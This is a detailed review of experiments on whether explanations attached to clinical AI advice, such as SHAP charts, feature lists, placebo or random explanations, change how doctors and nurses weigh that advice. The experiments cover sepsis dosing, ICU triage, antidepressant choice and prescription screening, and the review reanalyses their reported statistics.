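Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, used weight of advice to compare advice with and without an explanation. They recruited healthcare workers online and analysed the answers of 28 people, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant read a patient's past diagnoses, estimated the chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack, saw the model's prediction and estimated again. Participants did this for two similar patients,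 seeing only the prediction for one and the prediction with an explanation for the other.

The predictions came from Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts future diagnoses from past ones. The explanations came from Doctor XAI, a feature-explanation method other than SHAP. It estimates how much each diagnosis influenced the prediction and takes the medical meaning of the diagnoses into account. Participants saw each past diagnosis as a dot, blue if it had mattered to the prediction and grey otherwise. Yellow dots marked diagnoses that the patient did not have but that would have changed the prediction. A short text summarized the reasons.

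The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it (p = 0.002). The model gave only a yes or a no, and the researchers treated a yes as 100%. At a weight of 0.31, a participant who first estimated 40% would raise the estimate to about 59% after a yes. Without the explanation, more than half of the participants did not change their estimate.

The explanation had no statistically significant effect on participants' confidence, their stated trust in the system or their intention to use it. In written comments on the plain version, 54% of participants asked for an explanation, but most were dissatisfied with the one they saw before or after that version. Some found the screen crowded, and one doctor complained that the explanation made the decision longer and harder. The explanation still changed participants' estimates, although this result comes from a small sample with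 only one case per person in each condition.

### Doses for patients with sepsis

Doctors treat the low blood pressure of severe sepsis with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. The right doses are uncertain, and practice varies widely. The AI Clinician is a model that suggests doses using reinforcement learning, a method that uses sequences of situations, actions and results to learn which actions tend to lead to good outcomes.

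*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, which its developers trained on the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis in intensive care in Boston. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. For each block, the model assigns the patient to one of 750 states, which group patients with similar measurements, and suggests doses of fluid and noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor. Another experiment with the model, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), included an interface that shows the estimated value of each of 25 possible actions in the patient's current state. These values come from records of past treatment, so a high value is not trial evidence that the dose works.

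Nagendran and colleagues tested an AI's dosing advice with 86 intensive-care doctors, who had a median of 11 years' experience. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for 12 cases from the anonymized records of intensive-care patients. Every doctor saw some patients in each of four conditions: patient data alone, data with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, data with the AI's suggested doses, and data with the AI's suggested doses and an explanation.

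Each doctor gave only one answer per patient, so the researchers could not calculate a weight of advice. Instead, they compared the doses that different doctors prescribed for the same patient. The table gives the average shift from the doses of doctors who saw only the data, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Added information | Fluid shift (ml per hour) | Vasopressor shift (µg/kg/min) |
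|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ± 86 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 ± 0.06 (p = 0.201) |
| AI suggestion | 90 ± 83 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 ± 0.09 (p = 0.010) |
| AI suggestion and explanation | 85 ± 60 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 ± 0.09 (p = 0.002) |

The AI's suggestions changed the doctors' prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase the change. For fluid, the average shift was 5 ml per hour smaller with the explanation than without it. The results vary enough that the explanation could still have a modest effect in either direction. The shifts count increases and decreases alike, so they measure how much prescriptions changed, not how closely they matched the advice.

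Nagendran and colleagues included a condition in which doctors received advice without an explanation. Otherwise, they would have found only that doctors with explained advice shifted their fluid doses by 85 ml per hour, and readers could easily have attributed the shift to the explanation. The experiment with Prescience had no such condition, so its result could be due to the prediction rather than the explanation.

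The explanation listed five features but did not show which ones had raised or lowered the dose. The researchers ranked each feature by how close the patient's value was to the average in the patient's state, the group to which the model had assigned the patient. A temperature of 38.2°C would rank near the top in a state where the average was also 38.2°C, even if temperature had no bearing on the dose. The list therefore helps explain why the model put the patient in that state, but not why patients in that state should get a certain amount of fluid. SHAP values for the dose itself might have had a different effect.

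Doctors took an average of 79 seconds per case with plain advice and 83 seconds with the explanation, and the times did not differ significantly across the four conditions. They rated the explanation's usefulness at about 2 out of 5. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely, so doctors' ratings of an explanation are a poor measure of whether it changed their prescriptions.

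Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of an effect. Plain advice may already have persuaded everyone open to persuasion. The explanation may have been too basic, and some doctors found its features physiologically implausible. Or the repetitive task may have led doctors to form an early habit of using or ignoring the explanation. The experiment recorded prescriptions but not the doctors' reasoning, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

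### Survival estimates under time pressure

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, studied triage, in which doctors decide who gets scarce care. They recruited 32 doctors from a department of anaesthesia and intensive care in Vienna and asked them to imagine a shortage of intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each doctor had four hours to review the paper records of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, estimated again and chose between intensive care and palliative care.

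The doctors believed they were working with two AI systems, only one of which explained its estimates. Both systems gave the same predetermined estimate for a given patient. The system shown was chosen at random, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. The explanation was a chart of influential factors that looked like the output of a machine-learning tool. Some factors were real and others fictional, and the researchers had generated all the values at random.

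The median weight of advice was 0.35 without the explanation (interquartile range 0 to 0.57) and 0.31 with it (0 to 0.54). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The researchers had designed the Vienna study to detect a difference of 0.2, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as the 0.31 difference in medians that Panigutti and colleagues found, but it could have missed a small one.

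Doctors did not change their estimates at all in 30% of cases, which lowered the overall median weight given to the advice to 0.33. In the remaining cases, the median weight was 0.5, so doctors typically moved their estimates halfway to the computer's.

Doctors typically moved their survival estimates only 4 percentage points towards the advice, but even this could matter for a patient near the threshold for admission to intensive care. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of admission rises from 50% at a final survival estimate of 50.6% to about 64% at an estimate of 54.6%.

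In February 2023, eight to fourteen months after taking part, doctors who still remembered the systems rated their trust in each. The median was 7 out of 10 for the system with explanations and 4 for the one without (p = 0.007). The doctors remembered trusting the system with explanations more, even though those explanations were random and the system had not influenced their estimates more.

This experiment shows that adding a technical-looking explanation does not always make doctors follow advice. The experiment is a poor test of how doctors respond to genuine attributions, because a doctor who read the chart carefully might have found good reason to doubt it. Laxar and colleagues report that doctors questioned some of the factors, which may have made them more sceptical of the advice.

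### Accuracy, speed and attention

The three experiments that included advice without an explanation measured changes in clinicians' answers, but an explanation could also affect accuracy, speed or where clinicians look. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patient records without AI, with a suggested dose, and with a suggested dose and an explanation. An answer counted as correct if it changed the dose in the same direction as an expert panel's recommendation and differed from the panel's dose by no more than 20%. Accuracy was slightly better with explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The design is useful because it includes advice without an explanation and scores the answers, but with eight clinicians it could easily miss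 a modest benefit.

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, participants saw a model's score alone for the first five cases and with an explanation for the next five. When they agreed with the model, they took a median of 48 seconds with the score alone and 38 seconds with the explanation (p = 0.04). When they disagreed, the medians were 61 and 84 seconds, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

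The researchers attribute the faster agreement to overreliance on the explanations. However, the cases with explanations always came second, so practice may have made the participants faster. Participants may also agree quickly because the model is obviously right, which is not overreliance.

There is some eye-tracking evidence that explanations can affect how people work without changing their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants reviewed AI advice on nurses' shift plans, with or without explanations. The explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they were. But participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which suggests that they used the explanation as a substitute for checking the plan. Scheduling differs from patient care, but a nurse who reads a SHAP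 chart could likewise spend less time on the patient's record.

### Why the results differ

The experiments of Panigutti, Nagendran and Laxar all compared explained advice with plain advice, but they differed in almost everything else.

| Experiment | Participants | Cases per person | Explanation | Effect of adding the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panigutti and colleagues | 28, mostly nurses | 2 | Relevant diagnoses in colour, with text | Median weight of advice rose from 0 to 0.31 |
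| Nagendran and colleagues | 86 intensive-care doctors | 12 | Five features typical of the patient's state | Fluid shift went from 90 to 85 ml per hour |
| Laxar and colleagues | 32 anaesthesia and intensive-care doctors | 59 | Chart of factors with random values | Median weight of advice went from 0.35 to 0.31 |

One likely reason for the different results is that plain advice had little influence in the first experiment, which left more room for explanations to increase acceptance. Doctor AI's advice was just "yes", which was hard to use for people who had to answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and most of them ignored it unless they also saw reasons. In the Vienna experiment, the advice was a probability on the same scale as the doctors' own estimates, so they could move their estimates toward it without knowing the reasons.

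The type of decision may also matter. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of AI information in sepsis treatment, found that critical-care clinicians felt friction when the AI intervened in standard decisions, such as whether to give fluid for low blood pressure. The researchers expect such information to be most useful when clinicians already see several reasonable options, as when they decide how much fluid to give. But the explanation had no measurable effect when Nagendran and colleagues asked doctors to make that kind of decision, so the type of decision cannot be the only thing that matters.

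The displays are hard to compare because they contained different information. Doctor XAI linked its reasons to specific diagnoses in the patient's history, while the list in the sepsis experiment showed how typical the patient was of a group. The Vienna chart contained no information about the computer's estimate except what was true by chance or design. None of these three displays showed SHAP values, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about SHAP. Prescience showed Shapley values, but its experiment had no plain-advice condition.

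The order in which information appears may also change its influence. In all the experiments that measured weight of advice, participants committed to an answer before they saw the model's. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, an experiment published in August 2026 found that people relied more on AI when they saw explanations before forming their own assessment. Clinicians in that experiment performed best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. The experiment used medical images and explanations written by language models, so the result may not apply to bar charts of laboratory values. Still, it suggests that experiments which ask for an answer first may underestimate how much explanations influence clinicians on a ward, where the score and its reasons often appear together before the clinician has decided.

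The studies provide only weak evidence that seniority explains their different results, although the explanation is plausible because the positive result came mainly from nurses and the other two from hospital doctors. In Vienna, the median weight of advice was 0.37 for residents and 0.25 for fully qualified specialists, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). In the sepsis experiment, doctors' years of experience were almost unrelated to how closely they followed the advice on fluid (r = 0.001) and only very weakly related to how closely they followed the advice on vasopressors (r = −0.086).

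Those comparisons show whether junior and senior doctors follow advice to different degrees, but not whether explanations affect the two groups differently. Nagendran and colleagues cite a more directly relevant experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which doctors who were not specialists in reading chest X-rays became more accurate when correct advice came with an explanation. A similar effect might exist for nurses who use a risk model, but Panigutti and colleagues had too few doctors to compare the professions properly.

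### Reviews of trust and acceptance

Systematic reviews draw on more studies, but they often combine designs that answer different questions. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on trust in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*. According to *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, the review found that explanations could increase trust when they were clear, concise and clinically relevant, but could have no effect or reduce trust when they were confusing, demanding or unsuited to the task.

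The experiments only partly fit these conditions. Participants in the heart-attack study found the explanation unsatisfactory and did not report more trust, but they gave more weight to the advice. In Vienna, doctors remembered trusting the system with explanations more, but did not give its advice more weight.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies on AI assistance in general, found that 28 reported greater trust, confidence or willingness to use the system, but only 11 reported a positive change in clinicians' behaviour. The review counts taking the AI's advice more and overriding it less often among the positive changes, although these are improvements only if the advice is good.

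The results for medical images look more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* covers 34 studies that measured effects on decisions. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of them, and four found no significant change in accuracy. Many of these studies compared doctors' accuracy before and after they saw the AI's output, so the gain may come from the prediction rather than the explanation. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included an explanation. An image explanation can also direct a doctor to a missed spot on the scan. A SHAP chart can similarly draw attention to an overlooked laboratory value, but that value is usually already in the record with a label and a normal range.

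### When acceptance improves decisions

Panigutti and colleagues used only patients whose heart attack the model had predicted correctly, so moving an estimate towards the advice always made it more accurate. The explanation could have produced this result either by helping people recognize good advice or by making them accept any advice.

Suppose a nurse estimates a 40% risk of heart attack for each of two patients, only one of whom will have one, and the model predicts a heart attack for both. With a weight of advice of 0.31, the nurse raises both estimates to 58.6%. The error falls by 18.6 points for the patient who has the heart attack and rises by the same amount for the other, so the average error stays the same. If the explanation is equally persuasive for right and wrong predictions, it reduces the average error only when the model is right in more than half of such cases.

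Even when a model is useful, the best weight of advice is often less than 1. Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's chance of survival at 40%, the model estimates it at 60%, and the best estimate from all the evidence is 50%. Moving halfway to the model's estimate gives the best answer, while adopting it fully makes the doctor's estimate 10 points too high instead of 10 points too low. The ideal weight depends on how accurate the doctor and the model are and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Laxar and colleagues did not compare the estimates with the patients' outcomes, so a higher weight of advice in their experiment would not have shown that the explanation helped.

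Doses in the sepsis experiment could not be scored as right or wrong, because experts disagree on the best doses. A larger shift towards the AI's dose could have helped or harmed a real patient. In a later simulation, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion, but some suggestions were unsafe.

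For Prescience, greater acceptance would have improved the predictions, because the model alone was more accurate than the doctors who used it. But clinicians can also accept too many recommendations. In Orlowska's thesis on tools that recommend whether to discharge or admit patients with COVID-19, clinicians followed explained recommendations 86% of the time, although only 50% of the cases were classified correctly. Even if every recommendation they rejected was wrong, they followed a wrong one in 36% of decisions. All three tools came with explanations, so the study did not measure how often clinicians would have followed the recommendations without explanations.

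*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of clinicians needing to reject advice to make good decisions. In a preregistered experiment, 228 American critical-care physicians made six complex treatment decisions with one of three types of AI advice. The types differed in how much of the reasoning they left to the physician, so the experiment is not a simple test of adding an explanation. The AI's recommendations had improved on the original doctors' decisions across 6,928 past patients, but were significantly worse in complex cases like those in the experiment.

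Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those given less prescriptive advice. Always following the simple recommendations would have led to the optimal treatment in only 31.8% of decisions.

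## Experiments in which the model's advice was wrong

Physicians in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues outperformed the AI because they rejected much of its advice. To find out whether an explanation helps or hinders clinicians in rejecting wrong advice, researchers have to give them wrong advice both with and without an explanation. Some experiments that seem to show harm from explanations instead compare wrong advice that includes an explanation with no advice.

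### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants. Of these, 195 were psychiatrists, and the median clinician had prescribed the drugs for ten years. The clinicians worked online, choosing drugs for hypothetical patients described in written cases. Each of the five cases described a person with depression who had already tried one common antidepressant without success. The person also had one medical condition that was a reason to avoid certain drugs and another that was irrelevant to the choice.

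For each vignette, five specialists in psychiatric drugs, with an average of 26 years in practice, rated 24 antidepressants as the worst choice (0), a fair choice (0.5) or the best choice (1). A drug's score for that vignette was its most common rating, and a clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs they chose.

Each clinician worked through 17 cases in random order. Five cases had no recommendation, eight had a recommendation for a top-rated drug, and four had one for a bottom-rated drug. The researchers told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, to keep them from forming a view of how reliable any one system was. In fact, the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, without a model, and gave the wrong ones the same favourable scores as the right ones, such as a 70% to 80% chance that the patient would stay on the drug for three months.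 One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease due to high blood pressure, although guidelines list it as less preferred for such patients.

Some recommendations had no explanation, and the rest had one of three kinds. A placebo explanation stated only that the recommendations used the patient's diagnosis codes. A feature-based explanation highlighted four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. A heuristic-based explanation gave prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. The placebo was there to separate the effect of seeing any explanation from the effect of its content.

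Without any recommendation, the clinicians' average accuracy was 0.357. The table gives their accuracy when they saw one.

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Incorrect recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Correct recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Incorrect recommendations significantly lowered average accuracy, from 0.357 unaided to 0.299 (p = 0.0018). Of the four conditions with incorrect recommendations, only the one with a feature-based explanation showed a significant drop when tested separately, from 0.357 to 0.262 (p = 0.004).

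That last result is the source of the claim that feature explanations make clinicians follow wrong advice, but it compares wrong advice accompanied by an explanation with no advice at all. The score drops by 0.095 in that comparison, and wrong advice without an explanation accounts for 0.059 of the drop. The explanation can account for only the remaining 0.036, the difference between 0.298 without it and 0.262 with it. Jacobs and colleagues do not report that difference as significant, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores (0.250 to 0.345 and 0.214 to 0.310) overlap over more than half their length.

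The drop was significant with the feature-based explanation and not with plain wrong advice, but the two drops may not differ much, because similar results can fall on either side of the significance threshold. Each clinician answered five unaided cases but saw only one wrong recommendation with each kind of explanation, so the unaided score is a more precise estimate than the others. A difference from the unaided score is therefore easier to detect than a difference between two explanations.

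The experiment therefore supports Jacobs and colleagues' conclusion that explanations do not protect clinicians from wrong recommendations. It gives much weaker support to their conclusion that explanations can make overreliance worse. The feature-based score is the lowest in the table, so some added harm is possible, but the experiment is too small to distinguish such an effect from chance.

Accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether clinicians followed the advice. A score can fall because a clinician picked the wrong drug that the researchers had chosen to recommend, or because the recommendation led the clinician to another poor choice. The researchers report how often choices matched the recommendation for some groups. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely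 familiar with it. Clinicians with greater familiarity tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful (r = 0.317), even though the most familiar group rarely followed them.

Most clinicians thus gave the recommendations little weight, whether right or wrong. Following every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 0.667, far above what the clinicians achieved with help (0.356) or without it (0.357). These scores depend on how five experts rated the drugs. A clinician who always chose a drug the experts considered fair would have scored 0.5, so these experienced prescribers often chose drugs the experts rated in the bottom category. All five experts worked in the northeastern United States, and others might have rated the drugs differently.

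The feature-based explanation resembled the short list of leading features that some hospital tools display, but it was not SHAP output, because there was no model from which to compute Shapley values. This difference matters most when the recommendation was wrong. If a real model had recommended venlafaxine for the patient with heart disease, its SHAP values might have shown that the heart disease counted for little, or even in the drug's favour, and a psychiatrist might have noticed the mistake. A researcher wrote the four plausible items in the experiment, so they could not reveal a mistake in this way. The experiment shows how clinicians respond when a wrong recommendation comes with a reasonable-looking list, which SHAP can produce but does not always.

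### Screening prescriptions

*How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of the explanation. Trust calibration means matching trust to how well a system performs. Twenty-six doctors and 15 pharmacists from three British organizations screened prescriptions, deciding whether each one suited the patient or should go back to the prescriber. A mock-up of a prescribing system showed them the patient's profile and recommended confirming or rejecting the prescription.

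Every participant screened ten prescriptions, two with plain advice and two with each of four types of explanation. In each pair, one recommendation was right and the other wrong. One of the four types was local explanation, a class that includes feature attributions such as those from LIME and SHAP. As in the antidepressant experiment, the advice did not come from a working model. The researchers wrote the cases with an oncologist and made them hard enough that both the advice and the explanation would matter.

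Naiseh's doctoral thesis, *C-XAI* (2021), gives the detailed results. Participants followed advice without an explanation in 50% of cases and advice with a local explanation in 69.5%. Their decisions were correct in 59.8% of cases without an explanation and 70.7% with the local explanation. Both differences were statistically significant. But explanations did not significantly change how often participants followed incorrect recommendations (p = 0.231 across all conditions).

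Because exactly half the recommendations were right, these totals also reveal how participants treated each kind. If *c* is the share of correct recommendations that they followed and *w* the share of incorrect ones, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{c + w}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{c + (1 - w)}{2}$$

Adding the two equations gives *c*, and subtracting them gives *w*.

| | Plain advice | Local explanation |
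|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| Decided correctly | 59.8% | 70.7% |
| Followed correct advice (calculated) | about 60% | about 90% |
| Followed incorrect advice (calculated) | about 40% | about 49% |

The figures for plain advice are only approximate, because the thesis probably contains a reporting error. It gives a standard deviation of 0.793 for accuracy in that condition, which is impossible for an outcome that is either right or wrong.

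With local explanations, most of the extra agreement was with correct advice. The share of correct recommendations that participants followed rose by about 30 percentage points, and the share of incorrect ones by about 9, which is about four people out of 41. The local explanation therefore reduced underreliance a good deal and may have increased overreliance a little. Naiseh, however, interprets the extra agreement as overreliance, and Naiseh and colleagues warn in the published article that explanations in general can cause it.

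The benefit may be smaller on a ward. Each participant saw only one correct and one incorrect recommendation with a local explanation, and the researchers wrote those explanations by hand. If they unintentionally made the reasons for correct advice more convincing than those for incorrect advice, participants would have found the two easier to tell apart than they would with a real model.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

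Researchers from the group that ran the earlier sepsis-dosing experiment moved the task from vignettes to a simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 intensive-care physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physician chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw an AI's suggested doses on a large screen and then confirmed or changed the prescription.

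The researchers invented the suggestions. Each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe suggestion was to sharply increase vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The suggestion for the first patient was always safe, to establish some trust in the system.

Physicians also said whether they would stop the suggestion if a machine were about to carry it out. They stopped 83% of the unsafe suggestions and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe suggestions rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Physicians made such requests in 57% of cases after unsafe advice, compared with 40% before any advice.

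Physicians who stopped a suggestion could still be influenced by it. On average, vasopressor prescriptions shifted by 0.08 µg/kg/min after an unsafe suggestion and by 0.01 after a safe one. An unsafe dose is further from what a physician would normally give, so moving even a small part of the way towards it can change the prescription more. In the cases where unsafe advice had a clear influence, the effect seemed to disappear among physicians who did not ask for senior help, so those most affected were often the ones who wanted the advice checked.

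The physicians wore glasses that recorded where they looked, with usable data for 19 of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used the recordings to check whether physicians consulted the explanations when the advice was unsafe. The screen showed four explanations at once: the five most important features, the patient cases that had most influenced the model, the predicted change in mortality, and a sentence on how much better the suggested dose was than the alternatives.

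Physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice (p = 0.002). Almost all the extra fixations were on the suggested dose. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group. Physicians also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice.

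Nagendran and colleagues also found no strong correlation between the number of gaze fixations and how far physicians moved their doses towards the AI's. The number of fixations on an explanation also did not correlate with how useful the physician later said it was.

These results suggest that the physicians recognized unsafe recommendations from the dose itself. An intensive-care doctor does not need a feature list to see that a patient with high blood pressure should not get much more vasopressor. The results are weaker evidence about whether explanations can help. The researchers showed the same explanation for a patient whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so a physician who studied it would have found no clue to the error. All the physicians saw explanations, so there is no way to compare their rejection rate with that of physicians who saw only the dose. Physicians might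 also consult explanations more often when errors are subtler, because the dose alone would not show whether the advice was wrong.

### Mistakes by working models

In all the experiments above, the researchers wrote the errors, but Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, used real ones. The errors came from two models trained on tabular patient data to predict whether patients who came to an Italian emergency department with COVID-19 needed to stay in hospital. One was a boosted-tree model, which the researchers explained with SHAP and with a method that produces if-then rules. The other was a Bayesian network, whose structure people can inspect directly.

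In the COVID-19 experiment that Orlowska's thesis also covers, ten specialists in emergency medicine or infectious diseases each judged ten patients. The models had classified five of the patients correctly and five incorrectly. The specialists agreed with the models 86% of the time, so they accepted at least 72% of the incorrect predictions.

This is a high rate of acceptance, and the explanations included genuine SHAP values. But the experiment had no comparison without explanations, and other features of its design also make it hard to blame them:

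- The correct predictions always came before the incorrect ones, which gave clinicians time to build up trust.
- A prediction counted as incorrect if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. A clinician who agreed that a patient could go home may have been making a sound judgement about a patient whom the hospital admitted out of caution.
- The researchers asked whether clinicians agreed with the prediction, not what they would have decided on their own.

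Bergomi and colleagues also report that SHAP had perfect fidelity, because it agreed with the boosted-tree model's prediction in all 50 cases. This is little evidence that the explanations were accurate, because SHAP values always add up to the model's output, however they divide it among the features.

A model's own confidence may not reveal its mistakes. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) reports how a group of clinicians, regulators and other experts responded to LIME explanations from a model of heart-attack risk. The explanations covered two patients, one classified correctly and one incorrectly, and the model was 97% confident about both. The group thought the high figure would make clinicians more confident in the correct prediction, but a clinician on a ward would see the same figure beside the incorrect one.

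### Written explanations and highlighted images

Larger experiments have compared wrong advice with and without explanations, but most involved medical students and language models. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 students. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong.

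Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The AI was right 73% of the time, so the net gain was about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would do more good than harm whenever the AI was right in more than about 44% of cases. But patients for whom the AI was wrong would be worse off with a tool that helps most others. Khanna and colleagues attribute the opposite effects to the explanations being equally persuasive whether or not the recommendation is good.

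*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students in which misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanations. In an imaging experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). With explanations, the reduction was 9.1 points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), so the explanations did little to protect them.

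A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any diagnosis, whereas SHAP values are calculated from the risk model's actual inputs and output. Students also know less than qualified doctors, so they are less able to challenge an argument. These experiments show that an explanation can make wrong medical advice more persuasive, but they don't show how often a SHAP bar chart of laboratory values will do so for an experienced physician.

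### Why an explanation might make wrong advice more persuasive

Explanations sometimes make clinicians more likely to accept AI advice, but they had no measurable effect on the sepsis doses in the vignette experiment or on the survival estimates in Vienna. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) is therefore too sweeping in concluding that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice. The paper also concludes that explanations do not necessarily help clinicians tell good advice from bad.

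People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without evaluating its content. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment consistent with this, in which advice influenced people outside medicine more when it came with an explanation, regardless of the explanation's quality.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports similar evidence from 46 physicians who saw a language model's answers, some with a supporting citation and some without. When a physician's own answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician switched 8% of the time without a citation and 65% of the time with one. Acceptance of wrong answers therefore rose more with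 a citation than acceptance of right ones. However, the answers with citations were different from those without, and may also have been more plausible in other ways.

Evidence from clinicians who saw feature explanations goes against this idea. The placebo explanation in the antidepressant experiment tested it directly, because the placebo had almost no content. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians were slightly more accurate with the placebo (0.311) than with no explanation (0.298), a difference well within chance. The random charts in Vienna had no measurable effect on reliance either. In the prescription experiment, participants followed advice with local explanations much more often than plain advice, but rated the AI's technical competence nearly the same (3.00 and 2.89 out of 5). They may still have used the explanation as a cue without being aware of it.

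Clinicians may be persuaded because the listed features match the patient's chart. When a SHAP display lists "lactate 4.0" first, the physician can check that value against the record. This check confirms only the model's input and would usually succeed for a false alarm too, but it may feel like verifying the prediction.

Clinicians seem to judge a SHAP explanation partly by whether it names the features they expect. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of cardiovascular staff, many participants said that SHAP explanations agreed with their clinical experience. One expected NT-proBNP, the heart-strain marker, to be the most relevant feature and commented, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." These comments do not show that the participants would have accepted a wrong prediction.

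The antidepressant experiment loosely fits this account. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians were least accurate with the feature-based explanation, which used facts from the patient's history, and most accurate with the heuristic-based one. The heuristic-based explanation gave prescribing rules that covered reasons to avoid a drug as well as reasons to choose it, so it could have exposed a conflict between the recommendation and the patient's other conditions. Jacobs and colleagues suggest instead that clinicians found the feature-based explanation easier to accept because it contained less information. The experiment doesn't show which reading is right, and the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

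Clinicians may also lack the time to check an explanation. Clinicians in the expert group that saw the LIME displays said they would need significant time to interpret how combinations of features made a patient high-risk or low-risk. A participant in Naiseh's interviews said of busy periods, "I won't have that time to validate the AI through its explanation." Naiseh connects this with dual-process theory, which holds that people often make routine decisions by quick rules of thumb and only occasionally reason slowly and deliberately. On this view, a clinician under pressure will notice that an explanation looks reasonable and not check it further.

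The times in the experiments are consistent with this idea but don't test it. Participants in the prescription experiment took 15 to 20 minutes for ten cases, including the questions about trust, which leaves at most two minutes per case. In the earlier dosing experiment, doctors with an explanation spent only four seconds longer on each case than those with plain advice. The physicians in the simulation suite took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient under no time pressure, and they stopped most unsafe advice. But they faced much more obvious errors, so the extra time may not have helped. To test this idea, researchers would have to give some clinicians a tight deadline and others none, and show both groups the same wrong advice.

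### When clinicians reject explained advice

In the simulation, physicians rejected most of the AI's extreme errors, even with four explanations on the screen that appeared to support them. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the "nurse" made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's decision about stopping the AI, and this failed 95% of the time. The two physicians who gave in and accepted an unsafe suggestion were both junior.

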